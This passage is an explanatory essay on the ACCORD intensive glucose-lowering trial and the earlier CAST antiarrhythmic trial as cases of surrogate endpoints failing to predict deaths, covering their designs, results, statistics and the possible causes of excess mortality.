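# The ACCORD Diabetes Trial as a Case of Surrogate-Endpoint Failure

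## Surrogate endpoints and the warning from the CAST heart-drug trial

ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) was a randomised trial of 10,251 people in the United States and Canada who had type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart attack or stroke. It tested whether lowering their blood sugar towards a normal level would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, in 2008, because more patients had died in that group than in the comparison group. The trial is now often cited, together with an older heart-drug trial called CAST, as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make the measure their target. Whether it is a good example depends on details that short retellings leave out, starting with the measure itself.

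That measure was HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and sugar in the blood gradually sticks to it. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. Patients can't feel their HbA1c, and lowering it is worthwhile only if that reduces their risk of outcomes they care about, such as blindness, a heart attack or death.

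### Why trials use surrogates

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that matters to patients, because they expect it to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, 2020) gives cholesterol as a surrogate for heart attacks and bone density as a surrogate for fractures.

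Surrogate endpoints are attractive mostly for statistical reasons. Suppose 3 in 100 patients have a heart attack each year and a new drug prevents one in six of those heart attacks. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, there would be about 30 heart attacks without the drug and 25 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. But researchers can measure blood pressure in all 2,000 patients, and it changes quickly, so a trial with a surrogate endpoint can be smaller, shorter and much cheaper. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a think-tank essay broadly in favour of surrogates, puts the cost of one extra year of a drug trial at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, including lost patent-protected sales.

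Surrogates are therefore common. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and how strictly the term is defined. Its companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, warns that such trials can also give inadequate information about harms. This follows from the arithmetic above, because a trial too small to detect whether a drug prevents heart attacks is also too small to detect whether it causes them.

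A marker can predict an outcome even if changing the marker would not change the outcome. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers does not lower the risk of cancer. Even when a marker is on the causal path to the outcome, so that improving it helps, a particular treatment can improve the marker and still do harm by some other route.

Many surrogates do work. For example, many drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. But a surrogate can be reliable in one disease and not in another. The Institute for Progress notes that the time before a tumour grows again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. It also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials)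 linking a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 showed consistently strong links.

Researchers test whether a treatment changes an outcome by randomising, which means letting chance decide who gets it. In ordinary practice, patients who get a drug differ from those who don't. They may be sicker, richer or more diligent about taking pills. Randomising enough patients makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference in deaths beyond what luck would explain must come from the treatment.

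Trials that follow patients for years usually report the difference between two groups as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for death means that patients in the first group are dying at 1.5 times the rate of patients in the second, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Relative risk is a simpler measure, the share of patients in one group who had the event divided by the share in the other. Either figure comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the treatment may have made no difference.

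### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists trusted ventricular extra beats as a marker of risk after a heart attack. These beats start too early, in the heart's lower chambers, and some patients have them frequently after a heart attack. Several large studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. Maloney (1989) pointed out in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this held regardless of how well the heart was pumping. Existing drugs could get rid of the extra beats.

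Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and research official, later set out the reasoning in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), published by the US National Institutes of Health. Extra heartbeats mean a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs suppress extra beats, so the drugs should reduce sudden death. Many doctors found this so obvious that they thought a trial with a placebo (a dummy pill) would be unethical. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs.

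The trial the sceptics wanted, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling in 1987, after a pilot study with about 500 patients. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored it and describes the design in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had survived a heart attack, had six or more extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, and had few or no symptoms from the extra beats. In a run-in phase before randomisation, doctors openly tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% on one of the drugs could continue. They were then randomly assigned to either that drug or a matching placebo.

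The run-in gave the theory a favourable test, because only patients whose beats the drugs had suppressed went on to randomisation. If the drugs then failed to save lives, the reason could not be that they had failed to suppress the beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 2,309 patients had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, and that 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and gone on to randomisation.

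In April the trial's safety board was surprised to find in the interim data that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs.

Those are the preliminary figures, and retellings often confuse them with the final ones, which came out in 1991. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, a disordered heart rhythm, accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Other heart causes accounted for 17 and 5, and causes unrelated to the heart for 3 and 5.

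Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, chest pain and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A doctor following a treated patient who later died would have seen a much cleaner heart trace and no unusual side effects before the death, so the harm could be detected only by comparison with a placebo group.

The CAST data also show how the marker could mislead. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest of patients whose beats were hard to suppress. After statistical adjustment for differences in age and heart function, the ratio was still 0.66. Easily suppressed beats were a sign that a patient was at lower risk to begin with, so a doctor who compared responders with non-responders, without randomising anyone, would have found that the responders lived longer and would naturally, but wrongly,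 have credited the drug.

Moricizine stayed in the trial for a second phase, CAST-II, which also stopped early because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo.

### How the drugs may have killed

Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, the gates in heart cells through which sodium rushes in to set off each beat. This makes a stray impulse less likely to start an extra beat, as doctors intended, but it also slows the electrical signal. Normally the signal sweeps across the heart once and dies out, because each cell needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. If the signal is slow and some patches recover later than others, it can be blocked in one direction, travel round the other way and return to cells that are ready to fire. The signal then keeps circling, which cardiologists call re-entry, and this can lead to cardiac arrest.

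Starmer, Lastra and colleagues (1991), in *Proarrhythmic Response to Sodium Channel Blockade*, simulated this in a computer model of a strand of heart tissue. Without a drug, an extra beat could trigger re-entry only if it fell within a 6-millisecond window after the previous beat. With a simulated drug that released the sodium channels slowly, the window opened later, which makes extra beats harder to start, but it lasted 38 milliseconds. On this account, the same drug action improved the surrogate by making extra beats rarer and caused harm by making each remaining one more dangerous.

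Ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, probably made the drugs more dangerous. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, used the CAST records to count sudden deaths and non-fatal events that they took to be ischaemic, such as new chest pain and repeat heart attacks. The totals were almost the same, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, against 17 on placebo. The drugs seem to have made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived.

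A further analysis, *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, split the patients by type of heart attack. Among those who had had a non-Q-wave attack, which typically damages only part of the thickness of the heart wall, 8.7% of patients on the drugs died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.0% on placebo. This fits the ischaemia explanation, since such attacks tend to leave living muscle with a poor blood supply.

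These post hoc analyses, devised after the results were known, can suggest causes but cannot establish them. Moricizine unbinds from sodium channels far faster than the other two drugs. According to the simulation, this should have made it less dangerous, but CAST-II still ended with excess deaths. Slowed conduction and re-entry in heart muscle with a poor blood supply nonetheless remain the leading explanation, and Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) still favour this explanation in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. They also think that doctors have applied CAST's findings too broadly. More than a third of its patients had had no treatment to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, and flecainide may be much safer in people whose hearts have a good blood supply.

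CAST established that these drugs killed patients like those in the trial, but it left open whether having fewer extra beats is good, bad or irrelevant, a question that matters a good deal for ACCORD. Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, point out that the trial compared staying on a drug with coming off it, so the result combines the effect of suppressing extra beats with everything else the drug does. Extra beats may contribute to sudden death while the drugs killed by a separate route, in which case a drug without that other effect might save lives. The harm may instead lie in this way of suppressing them. Or damaged heart muscle may cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppression was never going to help.

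*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the episode was more a case of massive industry bias than an innocent mistake about evidence. Maloney had complained in 1989 that advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' ability to cause arrhythmias. Marketing surely helped the drugs become so widely used, but it was persuasive because the surrogate endpoint was plausible.

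### The case for HbA1c before 2008

Diabetes specialists had a similar, seemingly good argument for lowering HbA1c. The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes Study Group (2008) summarised it in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, which reported ACCORD's results. In observational studies, which follow people without assigning treatment, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with about 18% more cardiovascular events, 12 to 14% more deaths, and 37% more eye disease or kidney failure. These figures allowed for other known risk factors.

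If the 18% reflected only cause and effect, lowering HbA1c by one point should cut cardiovascular events by about 15% (1 divided by 1.18 is roughly 0.85). But the figure comes from comparing different people. Someone with an HbA1c of 9% may have had diabetes for longer than someone at 7%, or have a form of it that resists treatment, and adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured. The comparison also cannot show what happens when doctors use several drugs at once to lower a person's HbA1c from 9% to 7%.

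Unlike extra heartbeats, HbA1c had support from a randomised trial that measured clinical outcomes. In the United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), patients on intensive glucose-lowering treatment had significantly fewer diabetes-related events when seven kinds were counted together. This is a serious argument for treating high blood sugar. However, the UKPDS found no significant effect on cardiovascular events and deaths taken separately.

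Two other trials suggested possible harm from glucose-lowering treatment. In a small feasibility trial among US veterans, patients who received intensive treatment had more cardiovascular events, though the difference could have been due to chance. In the University Group Diabetes Program, patients on the glucose-lowering drug tolbutamide had higher mortality.

Guidelines nevertheless recommended near-normal HbA1c for selected patients. The US Food and Drug Administration also relied on surrogate endpoints for all 26 diabetes drugs it approved between 2003 and 2012, according to a HealthNewsReview article that the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted in 2018.

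Nobody had tested the central claim in a trial with enough patients and enough heart attacks, strokes and deaths to detect a realistic effect of glucose lowering on cardiovascular outcomes. The ACCORD investigators designed their trial to do this.

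## The ACCORD experiment and its results

ACCORD compared two HbA1c targets, whereas CAST had compared specific drugs with a placebo. The NHLBI sponsored both trials, and 77 clinics enrolled patients for ACCORD between 2001 and 2005.

### The patients and the two strategies

Patients needed an HbA1c of at least 7.5% to join, and had to be either 40 to 79 years old with existing cardiovascular disease, or 55 to 79 with early signs of it or at least two further risk factors, such as smoking, obesity or high blood pressure. The investigators excluded people with frequent or recent serious episodes of low blood sugar, and people unwilling to inject insulin or test their blood at home. Participants were 62 years old on average and had had diabetes for about ten years. A third had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The UKPDS, by contrast, had enrolled people with newly diagnosed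 diabetes.

The investigators randomly assigned 5,128 patients to the intensive arm, with an HbA1c target below 6.0%, and 5,123 to the standard arm, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. According to a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) press release, *For Safety, NHLBI Changes Intensive Blood Sugar Treatment Strategy in Clinical Trial* (2008), adults without diabetes typically have levels below 6%, and the standard target was close to what Americans with diabetes achieved on average. The intensive target was well below the 7% ceiling that the American Diabetes Association recommended for most patients.

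Doctors in both arms could use any major class of diabetes drug, including insulin, metformin, sulfonylureas (which make the pancreas release more insulin) and rosiglitazone (which makes the body respond better to insulin). The doctors adjusted each patient's drugs according to the assigned target and the patient's response. Patients in the intensive arm came in every month for four months and then every two months, with at least one phone call between visits. Patients in the standard arm came in every four months. Each patient also entered a second randomised comparison, either of two blood-pressure targets or of the lipid drug fenofibrate with a placebo, an arrangement called a factorial design.

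Patients and doctors knew which arm each patient was in, because doctors had to know a patient's target to adjust doses towards it. The laboratory that measured HbA1c and the committee that classified the main outcomes did not know. Blinding matters more for classifying causes of death, which takes some judgement, than for counting deaths.

The primary outcome, which the investigators had chosen in advance to judge the treatment, was the first occurrence of a nonfatal heart attack, a nonfatal stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. They planned to follow patients for an average of 5.6 years, which would give the trial an 89% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in that outcome. Death from any cause was one of several secondary outcomes.

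### HbA1c fell and deaths rose

HbA1c changed largely as the investigators had intended. The median in the intensive arm fell from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months and to 6.4% at one year, and stayed there. In the standard arm it settled at 7.5%, the level anticipated in NHLBI's *Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) Trial Protocol* (2009).

Most patients in the intensive arm did not reach the target of an HbA1c below 6.0%. At one year, only about a quarter of them were at 6.1% or lower. ACCORD therefore tested the effects of trying to get patients below 6.0%, including everything doctors did in the attempt, rather than the effects of living at that level.

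Doctors changed the drugs or doses of intensive-arm patients 4.4 times a year on average, compared with 2.0 times in the standard arm. Each year, 3.1% of intensive-arm patients had an episode of low blood sugar that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% in the standard arm. After three years, patients had gained an average of 3.5 kg in the intensive arm and 0.4 kg in the standard arm.

*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* gives the results after an average of 3.5 years:

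| Outcome | Intensive arm | Standard arm | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 257 (5.0%) | 203 (4.0%) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Nonfatal stroke | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.50) |
| Primary outcome | 352 (6.9%) | 371 (7.2%) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |

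The intensive arm had one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years, or about 3 per 1,000 patients a year. This was a much smaller harm than in CAST, which had one extra death for every 21 patients over ten months. Patients in both arms of ACCORD died at lower rates than similar patients in earlier population studies, so without a randomised standard arm for comparison, the intensive arm's death rate would probably have looked favourable.

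Most of the extra deaths were cardiovascular, even though nonfatal heart attacks became less common. In the primary outcome, a nonfatal heart attack and a cardiovascular death each counted as one event, so the fall in heart attacks offset the rise in deaths, and the total was slightly lower with intensive treatment. Anyone who looked only at the primary outcome would have concluded that the strategy had little effect.

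### The decision to stop

An independent committee of ten experts, appointed by NHLBI, reviewed the interim results about every six months. Its members had expertise in fields including diabetes, heart disease, statistics and medical ethics, and they monitored outcomes including the primary outcome and deaths from any cause. The doctors treating the patients did not see these results.

The planners had expected that such a complicated protocol might cause problems. Byron Hoogwerf, who led the trial's Cleveland Clinic site, later recalled in *In reply*, a letter to a medical journal, that they had considered drug combinations in particular a possible safety concern. The protocol describes some evidence for this concern from a part of the UKPDS. Patients who had metformin added to a sulfonylurea had 60% higher mortality, though the excess disappeared when researchers combined the data with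 those of other patients.

The committee followed the gap in deaths between the two arms for several months. On 8 January 2008, in a planned safety analysis, it concluded that the harm outweighed any potential benefit and recommended ending the intensive treatment. NHLBI agreed. Patients learned of the decision on 5 February and the public a day later, 17 months before the trial's planned end. Doctors then moved patients in the intensive arm to the standard target. According to a copy of the trial's registry record on trials.co, this took about 0.2 years, which is why later papers report 3.7 years of intensive treatment and the 2008 paper reports 3.5.

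The committee had some reason to continue the trial. Deaths in the two arms began to diverge after about one year, but after about three years the primary outcome began to shift in favour of intensive treatment, because patients in that arm had fewer nonfatal heart attacks. The investigators suggested that any benefit might take several years to appear, with a higher risk of death in the meantime. Only a longer trial could have settled this, and it would have exposed patients in the intensive arm to that risk.

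### Predicted and observed deaths

The observational studies found 12 to 14% more deaths for each extra point of HbA1c. If that association were entirely causal, the 1.1-point difference between the two arms (7.5 minus 6.4) would predict a hazard ratio of about 0.87 (1/1.13^1.1, using 13% as the middle of the range). The arms were almost equal in size and 203 patients died in the standard arm, so the predicted number of deaths in the intensive arm was about 177, compared with the 257 that occurred.

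Chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 80 deaths between the prediction and the result. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.46, which excludes the predicted 0.87. If the true ratio were 0.87, chance would produce a result as far from it as 1.22 in fewer than one trial in a thousand. If the treatment made no difference (a true ratio of 1), chance would produce a difference between the groups as large as the one observed in about 4 trials in 100. ACCORD is therefore much stronger evidence against the predicted benefit than evidence of harm.

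The predicted ratio of 0.87 may overstate the benefit to expect from the trial. People with high HbA1c in observational studies have often had it for many years, and lowering it for 3.5 years may not be long enough to undo the damage. Accounting for this would move the predicted ratio towards 1, but not past it. A slow benefit can therefore explain why the treatment didn't save lives, but not why more people died.

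The same arithmetic works far better for heart attacks. The protocol cites a UKPDS finding that heart attacks became 14% more common with each extra point of HbA1c, which predicts a ratio of about 0.87 for a gap of 1.1 points. The observed ratio for nonfatal heart attacks was 0.76, with a confidence interval that includes 0.87. For all cardiovascular events, the 18% gradient predicts a ratio of about 0.83, which also falls inside the confidence interval for the primary outcome. So the observational studies may have been roughly right about heart attacks, but the strategy did not reduce deaths as fewer heart attacks should have.

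### How strong is the mortality finding?

The P value for the difference in deaths was 0.04, just below the 0.05 threshold that researchers conventionally use for significance. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. The investigators did not adjust the 0.04 for the number of times they and the committee had looked at the data.

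Each of those looks could produce a striking result by chance. The investigators ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups. If the treatment had done nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.003. Neither the increase in deaths nor the reduction in nonfatal heart attacks meets that threshold, though the reduction in heart attacks comes close, with a P value of 0.004.

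Early stopping also introduces bias. The measured difference between two arms fluctuates as events accumulate, and a committee is most likely to stop a trial when the difference happens to be large. Trials stopped early because of a difference therefore tend to overestimate it, even when it is real.

Still, the committee's job from the start included monitoring deaths, so researchers did not find the effect by searching through a long list of outcomes. The effect was consistent across the prespecified subgroups, and it remained when the investigators adjusted for differences in blood-pressure and lipid drugs.

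The investigators continued to follow patients until the trial's planned end, with both arms now aiming for an HbA1c of 7.0 to 7.9%. Over the full five years, the hazard ratio for death with intensive treatment was 1.19, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.38. NEJM Clinician reports that 7.6% of patients in the intensive arm died, compared with 6.4% in the standard arm. According to a commentary on Diabetes on the Net, the higher mortality persisted throughout the follow-up, even though HbA1c in the intensive arm had gone back up.

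This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-year figures include the deaths that led to the early end of intensive treatment. The percentages correspond to about 390 deaths in the intensive arm and 328 in the standard arm. Subtracting the 257 and 203 already counted in 2008 leaves about 133 and 125, nearly even numbers. That could mean the strategy was harmful and the harm faded once doctors abandoned it. Roughly the same pattern would also appear if chance had widened the early gap.

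After the trial ended, patients returned to ordinary care, and a follow-on study called ACCORDION tracked 8,601 of them. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports the results at a median of 8.8 years after randomisation. By then the original arms did not differ significantly in deaths from any cause or in the primary outcome. Cardiovascular deaths were still more common in the former intensive arm, with a hazard ratio of 1.20 (1.03 to 1.39), down from 1.49 during treatment.

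The original finding could still be real despite the neutral result for total deaths. If a treatment does harm only while patients are on it, several years of deaths under similar care in both arms will dilute the difference. The neutral result does limit how large any lasting harm could have been. Intensive treatment probably did raise mortality in these patients, though 22% is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The evidence is much stronger that intensive treatment failed to save lives at anything like the predicted rate.

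### The benefit for the eyes

Diabetes also damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in the United States. HbA1c was a more plausible surrogate for retinopathy than for heart disease, because doctors define diabetes by the glucose levels above which eye and kidney disease become much more likely.

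The ACCORD researchers photographed the retinas of 2,856 patients at the start and after four years. Graders who did not know which treatment each patient had received scored the photographs on a 17-step scale. Retinopathy counted as progressing if it worsened by at least three steps or required laser treatment or eye surgery. *Effects of Medical Therapies on Retinopathy Progression in Type 2 Diabetes* (2010) reported progression in 7.3% of patients in the intensive arm and 10.4% in the standard arm. The odds of progression were about a third lower with intensive treatment (odds ratio 0.67, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.87).

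The evidence on sight, which matters more to patients than a score on a photograph, is weaker. Of the 253 patients whose retinopathy progressed, 175 were counted only because of changes in their photographs, and had no laser treatment or surgery. In the eye study, about 16% of patients in each arm lost three or more lines on an eye chart in at least one eye. Across all of ACCORD, the figures were 19.1% in the intensive arm and 20.7% in the standard arm, a small and barely statistically significant difference.

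The effect on the retina did last. Researchers re-examined 1,310 of the patients about four years after the intensive treatment had ended. Neuroscience News' *Eye Study Underscores the Long Lasting Benefits of Controlling Diabetes* reports that retinopathy had progressed in 5.8% of the former intensive arm and 12.7% of the former standard arm. Average HbA1c was by then almost identical, at 7.8% and 7.9%, so the two groups' current readings would not have revealed the difference in progression.

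## Evidence on why more patients died and on HbA1c as a surrogate

In 2008 the ACCORD investigators could not explain why more patients had died in the intensive arm, and they spent years searching the trial's records for a reason. The possible causes were low HbA1c itself, severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar so low that the patient needs another person's help), the speed at which HbA1c fell, weight gain, and the drugs. The trial randomised patients to a treatment arm, but not to a fall in HbA1c, weight gain or a hypoglycaemic episode, so comparisons between patients who did and did not have these are observational. They have the same weakness that misled doctors before CAST.

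### Low HbA1c itself

The simplest explanation for the extra deaths is that near-normal blood sugar is dangerous for people who have had diabetes for years. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* by computing a running average of each patient's HbA1c, updated every four months, and checking how it related to deaths.

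Very low averages were rare. In the intensive arm, average HbA1c was at or below 6% at only 4.4% of visits and 7% or higher at 40.5%. Mortality in that arm also rose with average HbA1c, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Each extra point was associated with 66% higher mortality (hazard ratio 1.66, confidence interval 1.46 to 1.89), compared with 14% in the standard arm (hazard ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.38). Intensive treatment appeared to carry extra risk only for patients whose average stayed above 7%. According to MDedge's *ACCORD Mined for Clues About Cardiovascular Deaths*, intensive-arm patients who died had also recorded more high readings on their home glucose meters than survivors had, but not more low ones.

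The 66% increase in deaths per point of HbA1c in the intensive arm seems too steep to be good evidence that high HbA1c caused the deaths and that low HbA1c is safe. Earlier observational studies had found 12 to 14% more deaths per point, about what Riddle and colleagues found in the standard arm. High blood sugar is unlikely to become several times more dangerous because a patient's doctor has a stricter target.

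A more likely reason is that an HbA1c of 7.5% meant treatment was going to plan in the standard arm, whereas in the intensive arm it meant that HbA1c had stayed above target despite frequent visits and extra drugs. Patients in the second group may have been sicker to begin with, or may not have been taking their medicines. If their doctors kept adding drugs to reach the target, they may also have been the most heavily medicated, and the treatment could have harmed them without lowering their HbA1c much. When Riddle and colleagues compared patients with the same average HbA1c, the hazard ratio for intensive treatment rose from 1.25 to 1.82, as one would expect if the comparison matched patients whose treatment had failed with ordinary patients. In CAST, too, patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress were at lower risk whatever the drug did.

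A later analysis of ischaemic heart disease in ACCORD has the same problem. The intensive arm had fewer ischaemic events, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for HbA1c, which suggests that lower blood sugar prevented some heart attacks. But patients with persistently high HbA1c might have had other characteristics that put them at risk (NEJM, 2014).

Low HbA1c is still unlikely to be the main cause of the extra deaths, because so few patients had it and the deaths were not concentrated among them. This does not show that keeping HbA1c below 6% for years would be safe.

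### Severe hypoglycaemia

Severe hypoglycaemia seemed the obvious explanation for the extra deaths, because it was about three times as common in the intensive arm and can plausibly cause sudden death. Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, describe how low blood sugar triggers a surge of adrenaline and related hormones, which delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat and makes dangerous rhythms more likely.

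Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, examined 451 of the 460 deaths that had occurred by the time the intensive treatment ended. In both arms, patients who had had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia died at a higher rate than those who had not, 2.8% a year against 1.2% in the intensive arm and 3.7% against 1.0% in the standard arm. But most of the patients who died had never reported an episode. If the whole association were causal, the episodes would explain an estimated 15 deaths in the intensive arm and 10 in the standard arm, and so only 5 of the 57 extra deaths in the intensive arm.

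The death rate was also higher in the intensive arm among patients who had never had a hypoglycemic episode needing medical help, who made up about nine-tenths of that arm. The hazard ratio for death among such patients was 1.25 (1.03 to 1.52), almost the same as for the whole trial.

Clinicians who did not know which arm a patient had been in also reviewed each of the 451 deaths. They judged that hypoglycaemia had definitely played a role in one, probably in three and possibly in 38. These judgements are uncertain because hardly anyone had measured the patient's blood glucose at the time of death, so the reviewers had to rely on drug lists, reports of earlier episodes and how often the patient tested at home. If a patient's first severe episode set off a fatal arrhythmia during the night, it would have looked like an ordinary cardiac death. Patients did not routinely wear continuous glucose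 monitors, so nobody can count such cases. The deaths classed as possibly, probably or definitely related to hypoglycaemia included 27 in the intensive arm and 15 in the standard arm. Even if hypoglycaemia caused all of them, the difference of 12 would account for only about a fifth of the excess deaths in the intensive arm.

*The Impact of Frequent and Unrecognized Hypoglycemia on Mortality* (Seaquist, Miller and colleagues, 2012) examined milder episodes and low readings that patients had not felt. Both were more common in the intensive arm, but neither was associated with more deaths. Intensive-arm patients with more frequent low readings died at a slightly lower rate. Seaquist and colleagues suggest that patients who rarely had low readings may have had problems such as cognitive impairment, which raises the risk of death and makes a complicated treatment hard to follow. Their analysis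 cannot rule out fatal episodes, because patients could report only the low readings they survived.

In *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration*, Miller, Bonds and colleagues (2010) found that patients with higher average HbA1c were more prone to severe hypoglycaemia, the reverse of what one might expect. Each extra point of average HbA1c went with a 15% higher risk of an episode needing medical help in the intensive arm, and a 76% higher risk in the standard arm. Riddle and colleagues had also located the extra deaths among patients whose average HbA1c stayed high.

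This fits the view of Ferhatbegović and colleagues that severe hypoglycaemia is more a marker of vulnerability than a proven cause of cardiovascular death. They point out that in ADVANCE, another large trial of intensive treatment, severe hypoglycaemia also predicted lung, digestive and skin problems, which low blood sugar has no obvious way of causing. Hypoglycaemia probably killed some ACCORD patients, but the evidence suggests it did not cause most of the excess deaths.

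### Speed, weight gain and drugs

The evidence does not support some doctors' suspicion that the speed of the fall in HbA1c was itself harmful. Median HbA1c in the intensive arm fell by 1.4 points in the first four months, and if the speed was harmful, the patients with the largest early falls should have done worst. Riddle and colleagues found that intensive-arm patients with moderate or large falls in the first year died at about the same rate as standard-arm patients, while those with little or no fall seemed to be at higher risk. The extra deaths also came later than this theory would suggest. Death rates in the two arms were about equal over the first two years, and in the third year the rate in the intensive arm was twice as high. A delayed effect is possible, but nobody has shown one.

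Weight gain has a similar problem as an explanation for the deaths. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for weight change, severe hypoglycaemia and patients' baseline characteristics, and still found a hazard ratio of 1.25 for intensive treatment. If weight gain had caused the deaths, the adjustment should have lowered the ratio. The test is crude, however, because they sorted patients into only three groups (lost more than 5 kg, gained more than 5 kg, or neither).

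Insulin was a more plausible explanation for the deaths, because doctors gave more of it to patients whose HbA1c would not come down. In *Insulin Dose and Cardiovascular Mortality in the ACCORD Trial*, Siraj, Rubin and colleagues (2015) followed prescriptions for 10,163 patients over about five years. In the intensive arm, 79% used insulin at some point, compared with 62% in the standard arm. Before adjustment, each extra daily unit per kilogram of body weight was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.83 for cardiovascular death. Adjusting for patients' baseline characteristics, including their health, reduced this to 1.21, and full adjustment reduced it to 0.99 (0.74 to 1.34). Patients on high doses had more heart failure, nerve damage and cardiovascular disease before the trial began.

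The insulin doses were also too similar to explain much of the excess in cardiovascular deaths. They averaged 0.41 units per kilogram in the intensive arm and 0.30 in the standard arm. Even if the unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.83 were entirely causal, a gap of 0.11 units per kilogram would raise cardiovascular deaths by only about 7% (1.83^0.11 is 1.07), whereas the trial's first results showed a 35% increase. In the randomised ORIGIN trial, which assigned 12,537 people with early diabetes or raised blood sugar to long-acting insulin or standard care, insulin did not increase cardiovascular events. ORIGIN's participants were at an earlier stage of disease than ACCORD's, however, and Siraj and colleagues accept that insulin might still harm some especially vulnerable people.

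The remaining possible explanation is the other drugs and their combinations. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* notes that intensive-arm patients used more metformin, more drugs that stimulate insulin release and more glitazones, the class that includes rosiglitazone. Suspicion of rosiglitazone was reasonable because it reliably lowered glucose in trials, yet some countries later took it off the market over its effects on the heart. By 2015, according to Siraj and colleagues, post hoc analyses had not implicated any specific drug.

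That is weak evidence that the drugs did not cause the deaths. Because doctors adjusted the drugs to each patient's response, researchers can't use the records to separate a drug's effect from the reasons for prescribing it. Giorgino, Leonardini and Laviola (2013), in *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, still list interactions between too many drugs among the possible causes. Only a trial that randomised patients to different drug combinations could test this properly.

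The cause of the extra deaths is still unknown. The pattern points mostly to harm from aggressively treating patients whose HbA1c stayed high despite treatment, but the same pattern would appear if those patients were simply the sickest. Chance may also explain part of the excess.

### Other trials of intensive treatment

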